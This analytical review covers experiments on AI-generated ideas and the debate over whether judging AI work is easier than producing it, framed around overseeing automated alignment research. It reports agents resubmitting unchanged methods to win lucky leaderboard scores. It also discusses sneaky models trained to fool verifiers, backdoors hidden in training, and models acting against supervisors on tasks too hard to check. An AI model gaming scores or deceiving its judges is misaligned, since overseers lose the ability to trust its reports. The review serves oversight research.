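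Teams with early access to the assistant scored 0.36 points higher than teams with late access, or 0.62 standard deviations (Hedges' g). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.65 points, so the true advantage could be small, and the difference is no longer significant under the strictest corrections for multiple comparisons. The evidence that early access is better than no access is stronger. Late access was not detectably better than no access.

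Nearly all of the early teams' 20 ideas came from the assistant, and the teams cut them down to about three proposals. The late teams reached the cut with four ideas, the same number as teams without AI, but mostly abandoned them once the assistant became available. Five percent of their final text matched anything they had written or discussed before the cut, compared with 22 percent for teams without AI. Teams were instructed at that stage to select and develop their earlier ideas, but late teams used 29 percent of their queries to ask for new ones, compared with 11 percent for teams with access throughout.

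### Why late ideas escape comparison

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a simple mathematical model. An idea that arrives early has to compete with all the others for a place, while a late one gets in without competing. Let M_k(N) be the expected average quality of the best k of N ideas, and let μ be the average quality of all ideas, which the researchers assume is the same for people and the assistant. A team with n ideas of its own and a ideas from the assistant can pick the best k from the whole pool, so the expected quality of its choices is M_k(n + a). A late team has already cut its n ideas down to k, and then adds r new ones without comparing them. Its average is

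(k·M_k(n) + r·μ) / (k + r).

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a team keeps two ideas. The best two of four ideas average 0.66, and the best two of 20 average 1.64. A late team that adds two unscreened ideas to its best two of four lowers its average to 0.33, and one that replaces its own ideas with unscreened ones lowers it to zero. The extra proposals also leave less time to develop each one, unless the assistant's help makes up for it.

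The late team could compare the new ideas before keeping them, but this would leave less time to develop the ones it has already chosen, which matters more close to the deadline. In the researchers' numerical example, a team compares a new idea only if at least half of the selection stage remains. A team that doesn't compare could instead discard the new idea. In the model it keeps the idea because it expects some credit for each proposal, and the researchers had told the students that quantity would count a little. Teams without this incentive might ignore late ideas, so late access may harm them less.

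The logs fit this account fairly well. Late teams put about 16 percent of the assistant's suggestions into their submissions nearly word for word, compared with 9 percent for early teams. Only the person who asked could see the assistant's answer, and 10 percent of the suggestions to late teams ended up in the submission without that person ever sharing them in the team chat, compared with 4 percent for early teams. Part of the difference arose because late teams asked for finished text more often.

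The experiment doesn't show directly that the early teams chose well, because the experts scored only submitted proposals and nobody knows whether the discarded ideas were worse. The late teams' results count against the explanation that the assistant's ideas were just better than the students', since their submissions also consisted mostly of material from after the assistant arrived, and they gained little from it. A more serious alternative is that the early teams had longer to work on the assistant's ideas. Huang and colleagues point out that the early teams led by as much in originality as in how fully they had worked out their proposals, which extra time alone wouldn't obviously explain.

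They also calculate that picking perfectly from 20 ideas instead of four should add 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 they observed. By the same calculation, the teams with access throughout should have gained about a third of a point from their 12.5 ideas, but they gained 0.48. That difference is within the margin of error, so the close match in the first case is not strong evidence either. If the teams were good at screening, the late teams should also have lost points by dropping ideas they had already screened. The researchers found no direct evidence of such a loss, as proposals from before the cut scored no higher than later ones.

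Late access looks better to a company that plans to pick one winner from each submission. The late teams' best proposal scored 0.43 points higher than the best from teams without AI, and only 0.22 points lower than the best from early teams. The late teams submitted more proposals, so their best one came from a larger set, but this leaves the company, rather than the team, to find it.

### AI judges and crowded pools

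Huang and colleagues also had ten language models score the proposals with the same instructions as the experts. The models' combined scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' scores, and both sets of scores were higher for teams with the assistant than for teams without it. But the gap between early and late access was 0.59 standard deviations in the experts' scores and close to zero (−0.08) in the models'. A company that used AI to judge the work would have concluded that timing didn't matter.

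The experts and the models disagreed partly because the experts gave lower scores to submissions with more proposals, while the models hardly did. But adjusting for the number of proposals, the share of AI-written sentences and the quality of the writing removes only about a third of the disagreement. The rest seems to come from different opinions of the same proposals. The models agreed well with one another, but they could share the same error. The experts agreed only modestly among themselves. No customer bought any of these products, so there is no outside measure of who judged better.

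AI selectors do not always do worse than human ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI raters of code inflated their scores and preferred their own work. Replacing the human selector with an AI still did not worsen the results, as long as a person wrote the instructions.

Their review also gives two reasons why a large pool can be less useful than it looks. In one brainstorming study, 94 percent of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine participants independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". A company that collects 20 ideas from each of many teams using the same assistant will have far fewer distinct ideas than it collected. People may also pass over the unusual ones. On Artbreeder, where users make pictures by remixing other AI pictures, people tended to start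 from simple, familiar images, although remixes of the more unusual ones became more popular.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Novelty had the opposite effect in an experiment on research ideas, where experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote proposals, and others reviewed human and AI proposals without knowing which were which. The AI system generated about 4,000 short ideas for each topic, about 95 percent of them duplicates, and then ranked them. In one arm, reviewers saw the ideas the system had ranked highest. In another, they saw ideas the paper's first author had picked from the same output.

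On a ten-point scale, the reviewers gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 for novelty, the system's choices 5.64 and the first author's choices 5.81. For overall quality, the averages were 4.68, 4.85 and 5.34. His choices therefore improved on the system's much more in overall quality than in novelty. Only 17 of his 49 choices matched the system's, so he did more than confirm its ranking. But he was one person, and he had designed the study. The reviewers also judged proposals, so their scores show only that he could pick ideas other experts would like.

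In a follow-up study by the same researchers, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either a human or an AI. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper, and other experts reviewed the results blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

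Selection could explain some of this. The AI ideas were the top-ranked of hundreds of candidates, while each human expert had written one. If the same features, such as a method that sounds original, inflated both the ranking and the reviewers' scores, this would be another case of the winner's curse, and trying out the ideas would have corrected the scores. Another possible explanation is that AI ideas of that time had more practical flaws, which are hard to see in a proposal.

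Both studies used models from 2024, so their figures are weak evidence of how good AI research ideas are now. The more lasting lesson is that experts who knew the field and had good reason to be careful gave higher scores to a group of ideas that turned out to be no better.

### Methods chosen by measured results

Trying out every idea avoids this problem if each trial requires few resources. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Their automated researchers, which were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to what a user believes) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

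Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a description of it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and put the method on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

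(score − original score) / (1 − original score).

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, multiplying them together and taking the appropriate root. If a method achieves 40 percent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, its ordinary average is 27 percent but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't reach the top by doing well on one test and ignoring the others.

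The top method on a leaderboard of about 150 probably owes part of its score to luck. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using different tests to choose methods and to evaluate them. For each fault, they picked the leading method that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model converses with another to provoke bad behaviour. They had not used Petri to choose the methods, so its scores were free of the winner's curse. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison, and the improvement carried over to larger models.

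Some agents deliberately sought lucky scores. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another random score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a resubmission with a lucky score.

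The check for side effects was weaker than the check for success. The program rejected a method only if the trained model had clearly become worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Because the test of instruction following used 200 prompts, a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores on this test fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten, even though some of the runs began with the same model. A person choosing among these methods might well have preferred one with a lower safety score that did less damage to the model's other abilities.

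### A contest between 150 tries and four

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had up to eight hours each and together submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This is weaker evidence about the quality of single ideas than it may seem. There were about four human ideas per fault and about 150 automated ones. Even if human and automated ideas were equally good and equally varied, the best of 150 would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the best of four. The agents could also learn from each result, whereas the people submitted an idea once and never saw how it did. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check for side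 effects and scored above zero. The geometric mean disadvantages anyone who can't try again, because an idea scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the unequal conditions and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

It is still a fair comparison of two ways of working. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a laboratory could spend the same budget on a few human ideas or many automated ones.

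The researchers also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from one the agents chose, and both groups ended up with similar scores. When a trial takes half an hour and the score is trustworthy, it seems to matter little whether a person picks the starting point. This doesn't mean that human ideas are useless, because all the runs could draw on the same survey of human research.

These conditions rule out a lot of safety research. Some faults have no benchmark yet, and others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research that people can assess only by reading it could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. This could happen even if no AI is trying to sabotage the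 work. A laboratory could then be wrongly confident that it had aligned its next model.

### How TASTE got its labels

Where no benchmark exists, people have to judge a proposal by reading it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge safety research proposals this way. The test required pairs of proposals for which researchers agreed on the better one, and that agreement was hard to get.

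They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, with several rounds of best-of-N selection along the way. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each question. After scoring alone, they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see whether a preference was more than one pair's opinion, Baig and colleagues compared it with the scores of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion:

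| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as the 50 percent expected by chance, and discussion did not change that. Discussion may have brought the two members of a pair closer to each other without bringing them closer to anyone else. Only preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion clearly agreed with the other pair's, and there were just 65 such comparisons.

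The proposals may have been unusually hard to separate because each had already survived several rounds of selection, which removes the obviously bad ones and narrows the range of quality. The readers also spent only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes for scoring all 15 and 60 minutes for discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

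More reading time would probably resolve only some of the disagreements. According to an analysis of the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17 percent of cases, and both had found the text confusing in 6 percent. But in 23 percent they disagreed about what an experiment would show, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which slower reading wouldn't settle. In another 21 percent they weighted things like importance and novelty differently.

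Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They treated that one researcher's preference as the correct answer for each pair. Scores from the other researchers agreed with it 77 percent of the time, which they use as their estimate of human performance. Agreement was 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another single researcher had scored both proposals.

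These figures measure how often researchers agree on clear cases, not how well a researcher would pick from a typical batch of AI proposals, where agreement was close to chance. Baig and colleagues also justified their filters by the effect on agreement in the same data, which could make 77 percent somewhat too high. However, they think their method of combining scores from different people makes it slightly too low.

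### What the models preferred

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time. The others scored between about 41 percent and the mid-fifties, which 92 pairs are too few to distinguish from the 50 percent expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents, which suggests that general ability does not make a model agree with these researchers.

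A model can score low by judging at random or by consistently favoring something the researchers don't. Fable 5's results suggest the second. It agreed with the labels on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60 percent comes from the same runs, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that on such pairs models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models' agreement with the labels on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

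AI judges can also fail by approving nearly everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals to test whether models can spot unsound ideas before anyone carries them out. On the subset that experts judged from the proposals alone, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, accepted all the sound proposals but rejected only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones. A stricter prompt raised this to 55.6 percent, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. If half of all proposals were sound, the stricter prompt would reduce the unsound share of accepted proposals from 49 to 37 percent.

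### Agreement with experts and being right

The labels in TASTE record which proposal a researcher preferred, not which would have led to better research. A model that matched these labels would be useful as a stand-in for a researcher's first reaction, and Baig and colleagues suggest using it to speed up feedback. How strongly a match indicates good judgment depends on how often the researchers are right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

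Suppose one proposal in each pair is better and researchers make mistakes independently. Their 77 percent agreement would then mean that each picks the better proposal about 87 percent of the time, because both would be right in 75 percent of cases and both wrong in about 2 percent. Fable 5's 60 percent agreement with the researchers would mean that it picks the better proposal only about 64 percent of the time, so it would be a much worse judge than they are.

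But researchers in the same small field read the same papers and could easily share a mistaken idea of what will work. Suppose instead that the labels are right only 70 percent of the time, and that a model picks the better proposal 80 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the labels. The model would agree with the labels on 62 percent of pairs: 56 percent where both are right and 6 percent where both are wrong. It would score much lower than the researchers on TASTE despite being better at picking proposals. Nothing in the results suggests that Fable 5 is such a model, but its score can't rule this out, because the test counts every disagreement with the researchers as an error.

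*TasteVal* (2026) instead judges a model's choice of experiments by how the experiments turn out, and by that measure the best model did better than the human experts. The two tests use different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. A laboratory that wants to know whether AI can choose its experiments should give more weight to *TasteVal*, since the purpose of choosing an experiment is to get a good result. But for questions such as what risks future AI systems will pose, the result may not arrive for years, and until then expert preferences may be the only labels available.

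## The argument that judging is easier than producing

The difficulty of judging safety proposals matters because some researchers hope to align future AI largely by judging what AI produces. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, made the best-known case for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argues that people need only build an AI that can make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve alignment once and for all, and can then spend their own time evaluating its work. The plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation, which he calls a very general principle.

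### Sports fans, smartphone buyers and peer reviewers

Leike takes many of his examples from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers assess their staff in far less time than the work takes. He also gives exceptions. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor ones. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours.

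His main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had separate committees review the same papers. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. Because most papers are rejected, the committees would often agree by chance. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have agreed 62.5 percent of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77 percent agreement would mean that each committee rejected nearly half of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed more often than they would by chance, but some of their agreement could come from shared mistakes.

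Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This is a good reason to think that people can recognise a sound idea when an honest author explains it, but a weaker reason to think they can do so when the author benefits from being believed whether or not the idea is sound.

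By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic than ever, but *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer. Anthropic's research on scalable oversight had focused on these tasks for much of 2025. Leike counts automated alignment research among them. He still expects alignment researchers to be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher, because it is in their own field. He considers it an unsolved problem to supervise models whose actions people can no longer understand.

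*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that some kinds of alignment research may be much easier to evaluate than others. *Can we safely automate alignment research* therefore suggests first automating the kinds that are easier to evaluate, and using a huge amount of that research to help automate "conceptual alignment research" safely.

### Four conditions

Leike doesn't divide his argument into steps, but choosing among a capable system's outputs is a safe way to supervise it only if four things are true:

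1. Some of the outputs are good.
2. The judge can recognise the good ones.
3. The process that produces the outputs does not seek out the judge's errors.
4. People can find the mistakes they accept, and undo them, before they do serious harm.

Sampling more only makes it more likely that there is a good output to choose. For example, a perfect judge could have found a good output among Kimi-K3's 20 attempts at nearly every business task. The principle that evaluation is easier than generation mostly concerns whether the judge can recognise a good output. Someone could accept the principle and still doubt that selection will work as oversight, because the judge may make too many errors, the system may exploit them, or nobody may notice until it is too late.

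### Problems whose answers are easy to check

The formal support comes from complexity theory, which studies how much work a computer needs to solve a problem. Suppose 100 switches must be set to satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". Anyone can check a proposed setting by going through the list once. Finding one that works may be much harder, since there are about 10^30 possible settings and no known method is fast on every such list.

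This problem belongs to the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, many problems have answers that are easy to check, but no method can solve those problems quickly in every case.

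John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, points out that this implies little about other tasks. NP contains only problems with answers that are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are hard to solve, but this doesn't tell us how many real tasks have easily checked answers. In the comments on one of his later posts, he argues that most don't. For example, someone who wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values could not write down a test that only the right fridge would pass. Another commenter replied that choosing a fridge is not a computational problem, so complexity theory doesn't apply to it. If so, P and NP can't support Leike's principle for such choices either.

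The definition of NP guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. A single setting that works proves that the conditions can be satisfied, but there may be no short proof that every setting fails. Safety claims often resemble "no" answers, since one harmful output can disprove them but no single harmless output can prove them.

### A program that halts

Wentworth also gives an example where judging is harder than producing. Anyone who can program can write a program that eventually halts, such as one that prints "hello". But no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

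Suppose a program H could always decide whether a given program halts. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D halts, and halts if H predicts that D runs forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, replied that the example compares an easy case of producing with a hard case of judging. He gave the analogy of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A person can make a 12-inch pile, while a judge given a pile of 6.0000001 inches will need very precise instruments. It still isn't hard to check that a 12-inch pile is tall enough.

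Christiano wrote in an earlier post that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. His examples include computer chips, computer science papers and physics theories. He doesn't think a judge has to catch everything, and wrote to Wentworth that a "meaningful probability of being caught" is "just what we need for AI delegation".

Wentworth answered that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. Both are right, but they are answering different questions. A manager deciding whether to delegate needs to know whether checking is easier than doing the work. That comparison isn't enough for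 someone guarding against a catastrophe, because too many errors could get through even if checking is easier.

### Sending back what the judge can't assess

Christiano's main answer to the halting example was that a judge doesn't have to decide every case. If he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he got would, he said, "I'm just going to send it back." For example, he could reject a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and ask for a simpler one. A judge who accepts only programs in which the number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop starts will never accept one that runs forever. This rule rejects many programs that halt, but the programs it accepts can still do a great deal of useful work.

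Leike makes the same reply in his 2022 essay. In his example, a model writes code that relies on some large number being prime, but it has only an "intuition" for this and can't offer evidence. An AI assistant points out the missing evidence, and people throw the code away. This works whether the intuition was right or the model was trying to sneak in a bug. (Real primality is a milder case, because people can understand and trust a statistical test. In a standard one, a number that isn't prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so it passes 20 independent rounds less than once in a trillion.)

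To see when rejection is enough, suppose a judge sorts 1,000 outputs by how they look:

| | Looks clearly good | Hard to assess | Looks clearly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Bad outputs | 5 | 395 | 500 |

If the judge accepts everything that doesn't look clearly bad, only 90 of the 490 accepted outputs are good, or 18 percent. Accepting only those that look clearly good raises the share of good outputs to 86 percent. The judge rejects 70 good outputs but still has 30. In an online discussion with Wentworth and Christiano, Leike similarly argued that wrongly accepting bad proposals matters much more than wrongly rejecting good ones, because computing power can supply more proposals.

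Suppose none of the good outputs look clearly good, perhaps because the task is too hard for people to follow any correct solution. The strict rule then accepts five outputs, all of them bad. A judge who noticed no mistakes in them would not know that anything was wrong. Even a judge with perfect judgment would have no good output to choose under the strict rule.

Leike describes a case like this, which he takes from other researchers' work on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. An AI that predicts human biology very well designs a drug but can't explain why it is safe. People could reject the drug and lose a treatment that works, or they could run trials, which might miss slow side effects. Similarly, someone who needs to know whether one particular program halts can't ask for a different program. Rejection works when the judge can ask for another answer, at least some good answers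 are easy to assess, and the loss from discarding good work is tolerable. Leike accepts that throwing out work a model "knows" to be right could be a significant loss, though he thinks research can tolerate it better than a product that has to compete in a market.

### Faults that buyers never notice

Being able to reject work protects a reviewer only when the reviewer knows the work is hard to assess. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that outputs that leave the reviewer unsure aren't very risky, unlike those the reviewer confidently accepts after overlooking a problem. The commenter expects a good reviewer to make this mistake rarely, but Wentworth thinks it is normal.

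As evidence, he points to the products in his house. He believes that if he picked one at random, such as a keyboard, a carpet or a water bottle, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice these faults when he bought the products because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects the same problem with alignment work that people delegate to AI. He thinks delegating most alignment research has a significant chance of working, but he doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

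Another researcher commented that their experience is the opposite. When they learn more about popular products, they mostly find clever design they hadn't noticed before. Neither researcher had counted examples, and Wentworth says a proper test would be possible but very expensive.

A second reply is that hidden faults don't contradict Christiano's claim, which is only that judging is *easier* than producing. A bad fridge would be a counterexample only if building a better one were easier than noticing what was wrong with it. This reply successfully defends the claim, but it gives less support to the plan to delegate alignment, because a fault that nobody notices can do harm no matter how hard it would have been to produce something better.

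### How many answers are acceptable

Whether judging is easier than producing also depends on what fraction of candidate answers is acceptable. Suppose this fraction is a, and a judge can recognise acceptable answers without error. Someone with no skill at the task can then produce one by drawing candidates at random and checking each until one passes, which takes 1/a checks on average. If drawing candidates takes almost no effort, producing an acceptable answer therefore takes at most about 1/a times as much effort as judging one. This limit is 100 million for an eight-digit password with one correct value, but only two if half of all candidates are acceptable.

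If only one answer is correct, anyone who can produce it can judge other answers by comparing them with it, so judging is never much harder than producing. This argument fails when many answers are acceptable. For example, someone who has written a working program can't use it to tell whether a different program also works. The producer can also choose a kind of program that is easy to understand, while the judge has to assess whatever program they are given.

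This makes the halting example a weaker objection. Judging whether a program halts is harder than producing one that does because so many programs halt, but that also means a judge who rejects nearly everything can still get one that halts. Rejecting most answers works less well when good ones are rare and hard to follow, which could easily be true of solutions to alignment.

In the same discussion as Leike's remark about rejection, Wentworth used the number of acceptable answers to argue that most alignment proposals people accept will be bad. He reasoned that, of all possible ten-page documents that look good, only a small fraction are also good, because being good is a demanding extra condition. If one document in a billion looked good to the judge and one in a trillion both looked good and was good, only 0.1 percent of the convincing documents would be good.

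Christiano objected that the same argument would imply that almost all human research is persuasive nonsense, which it isn't. No author, human or AI, picks at random from all convincing documents. He agreed that fooling a judge is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he thought that "it rapidly becomes easier to just do good work" in a long evaluation where well-informed critics point out holes. Wentworth replied that people can also trust the thinking that led to their own proposals, whereas an AI might present a line of reasoning that it had not followed.

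### How hard the system searches for mistakes

The important factor is therefore how strongly the process that produces the outputs favours those that fool the judge. Picking from a modest number of outputs can favour them only to a limited extent, because an output can be picked only if it is among the N drawn, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance on a single draw. Suppose one output in a million contains a dangerous flaw that the judge would rate above everything else. Picking the best of 100 then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of yielding such an output.

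Training has no such limit. If misleading outputs score 2 points more than the rest and λ, which sets how strongly RLHF favours high scores, is 10, their odds rise by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. An output that once appeared one time in a million would then appear more than 99 percent of the time. Real training may never find such outputs, but small models trained on flawed rewards have learned to make wrong answers more persuasive.

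The limit on picking also depends on dangerous outputs being rare in the first sample. If a model is trying to deceive its judge, they could be common there. Leike acknowledges that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than other work. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this would find nothing wrong with the code. Leike isn't sure that evaluation is easier than generation for code that may be too dangerous to run. Rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

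Wentworth and Christiano disagreed about how to look for such cases. Christiano asked for software with a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once explained. Wentworth answered that people wouldn't notice cases they couldn't recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. Christiano suggested looking instead for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or 100 hours to confirm. This seems better, because it would show how quickly the work of judging grows before it becomes impossible.

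### Facts that models can recognise but not recall

AI models increasingly do the judging themselves, and for them too, judging facts is usually easier than producing them. A study reported in May 2026 tracked the knowledge of four families of open models, each at two sizes, through several phases of training. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and as they learned other things, they retained more of their ability to verify it than of their ability to produce it.

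A wider gap isn't always useful, though. When the researchers taught the models that a fact had changed, some accepted both the old answer and the new one. Such a model might confirm that a country's current leader is in office and then confirm the same of the previous one. It would still recognise the right answer, but it couldn't be used to choose between the two. Tests of frontier models showed similar patterns.

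Some earlier results seem to contradict this argument. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues tested how well text and image models produce material and how well they understand it. The tests of understanding included choosing the right option and answering questions about their own output. The models could outperform people at producing material but did worse than people at understanding it.

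The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The 2026 experiments compared a model's ability to verify a fact with its own ability to produce it, while West and colleagues compared models with people at each kind of task. Judging can be easier than producing for a model, and the model can still be a worse judge than a person who writes less well. Excellent work from a model therefore doesn't show that it understands such work as well as a human who could have produced it. The 2023 models are long outdated, but the distinction still matters to anyone who wants to replace a human judge with an AI.

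### Critics, provers and debaters

Under Leike's plan, people can judge with help from AI critics. A bug in a large program may be hard to find but much easier to confirm once a critic has pointed to the line and the input that triggers it. The person can then check one claimed flaw instead of searching for flaws, which takes advantage of the asymmetry in NP.

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) extends the idea to a series of levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, level-two tasks with an assistant that does only level-one tasks, level-three tasks with an assistant that does level-two tasks, and so on. Alignment research at level two would have no flaws that people could confirm if someone pointed them out. Leike agrees that level two alone would get people very far, but it is hard to know which level a task belongs to. A model might detect that a task was too hard for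 its supervisors and act without regard for what they wanted.

In an early OpenAI experiment, AI critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws in summaries. Leike found this encouraging because the model was no better than people at the task, which wasn't hard for them. But people who find more flaws may not accept fewer bad answers, particularly on harder work.

A later test came closer to measuring that. OpenAI trained a critic on programs in which people had planted bugs. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, although the test bugs were the same kind it had trained on. The researchers then asked people to tell correct programs from incorrect ones without running them. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. The result shows that a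 critic can become much better at finding bugs without clearly improving the human judge's decisions, though it doesn't show that critics fail to help.

Another approach is to train the system being judged to write answers that are easier to check. In an OpenAI experiment on school mathematics, an "honest" model was trained to give correct solutions and a "sneaky" one to give wrong solutions that looked correct. A small verifier learned to tell them apart, and both models were rewarded for convincing it. As training went on, people with a 45-second limit judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy fell. But the model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggests letting the model think in private before it writes a legible solution, which the researchers had not tried.

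In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, presumably because an opponent could expose a misleading argument. This is strong evidence that debate helps when both debaters can quote a text that contains the relevant facts, but weaker evidence about research proposals, where the debaters may disagree about what an experiment would show and have no text to settle it.

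A stronger verifier doesn't always help either. In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, adding a verifier shrank the gap between a smaller model and a larger one by 75.5 percent. But the researchers also found cases where a strong verifier had little advantage over a weak one, because neither helped meaningfully.

The share of flawed answers that judges reject can overstate how much assistance helps them, because a judge can reject an answer for the wrong reason. Suppose an assisted judge finds the true flaw in half of all flawed answers and raises a mistaken objection to 40 percent of the rest. The judge then rejects 70 percent of flawed answers but has found the true flaw in only 50 percent. If the answer's author responds to each mistaken objection and resubmits, and the same odds apply each time, the judge will eventually accept 37.5 percent of flawed answers instead of 30 percent.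 If mistaken objections were equally common for good answers, the judge would also reject 40 percent of those.

In a 2023 talk, Leike suggested a test that could reveal this. Researchers introduce a flaw into a real answer, then randomly assign people to see the original or the altered version, with or without AI help. They can then check whether people find the planted flaw as well as whether they reject the answer. The test is informative only if the planted flaws resemble those a capable model would make or hide.

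### Finding mistakes after accepting them

Some mistakes by the judge are acceptable if people can find and undo them in time. Leike wants people to keep evaluating AI systems after release and to improve their methods step by step. Developers improve much ordinary software this way, and it is a reasonable way to handle mistakes that people notice quickly.

Wentworth gives an example where a mistake is obvious but its source is hard to find. A company has 100 workers who each build one part of an expensive product, and the product works only if every part does. If each part has a 99 percent chance of being right, the product will work only 37 percent of the time. When it fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether their own part was at fault, and finding out could be a large project. In alignment research, even the failure might not be obvious, because a bad training method could produce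 a model that behaves well until people stop checking.

Mistakes in alignment research can also spread before anyone finds them. Leike acknowledges that this research needs closer scrutiny because it will probably shape the next generation of AI, which gives a misaligned system a way to gain power. If people accept four flawed methods while developing one generation, and have an independent 50 percent chance of discovering each before they train the next, they will discover all four only about 6 percent of the time.

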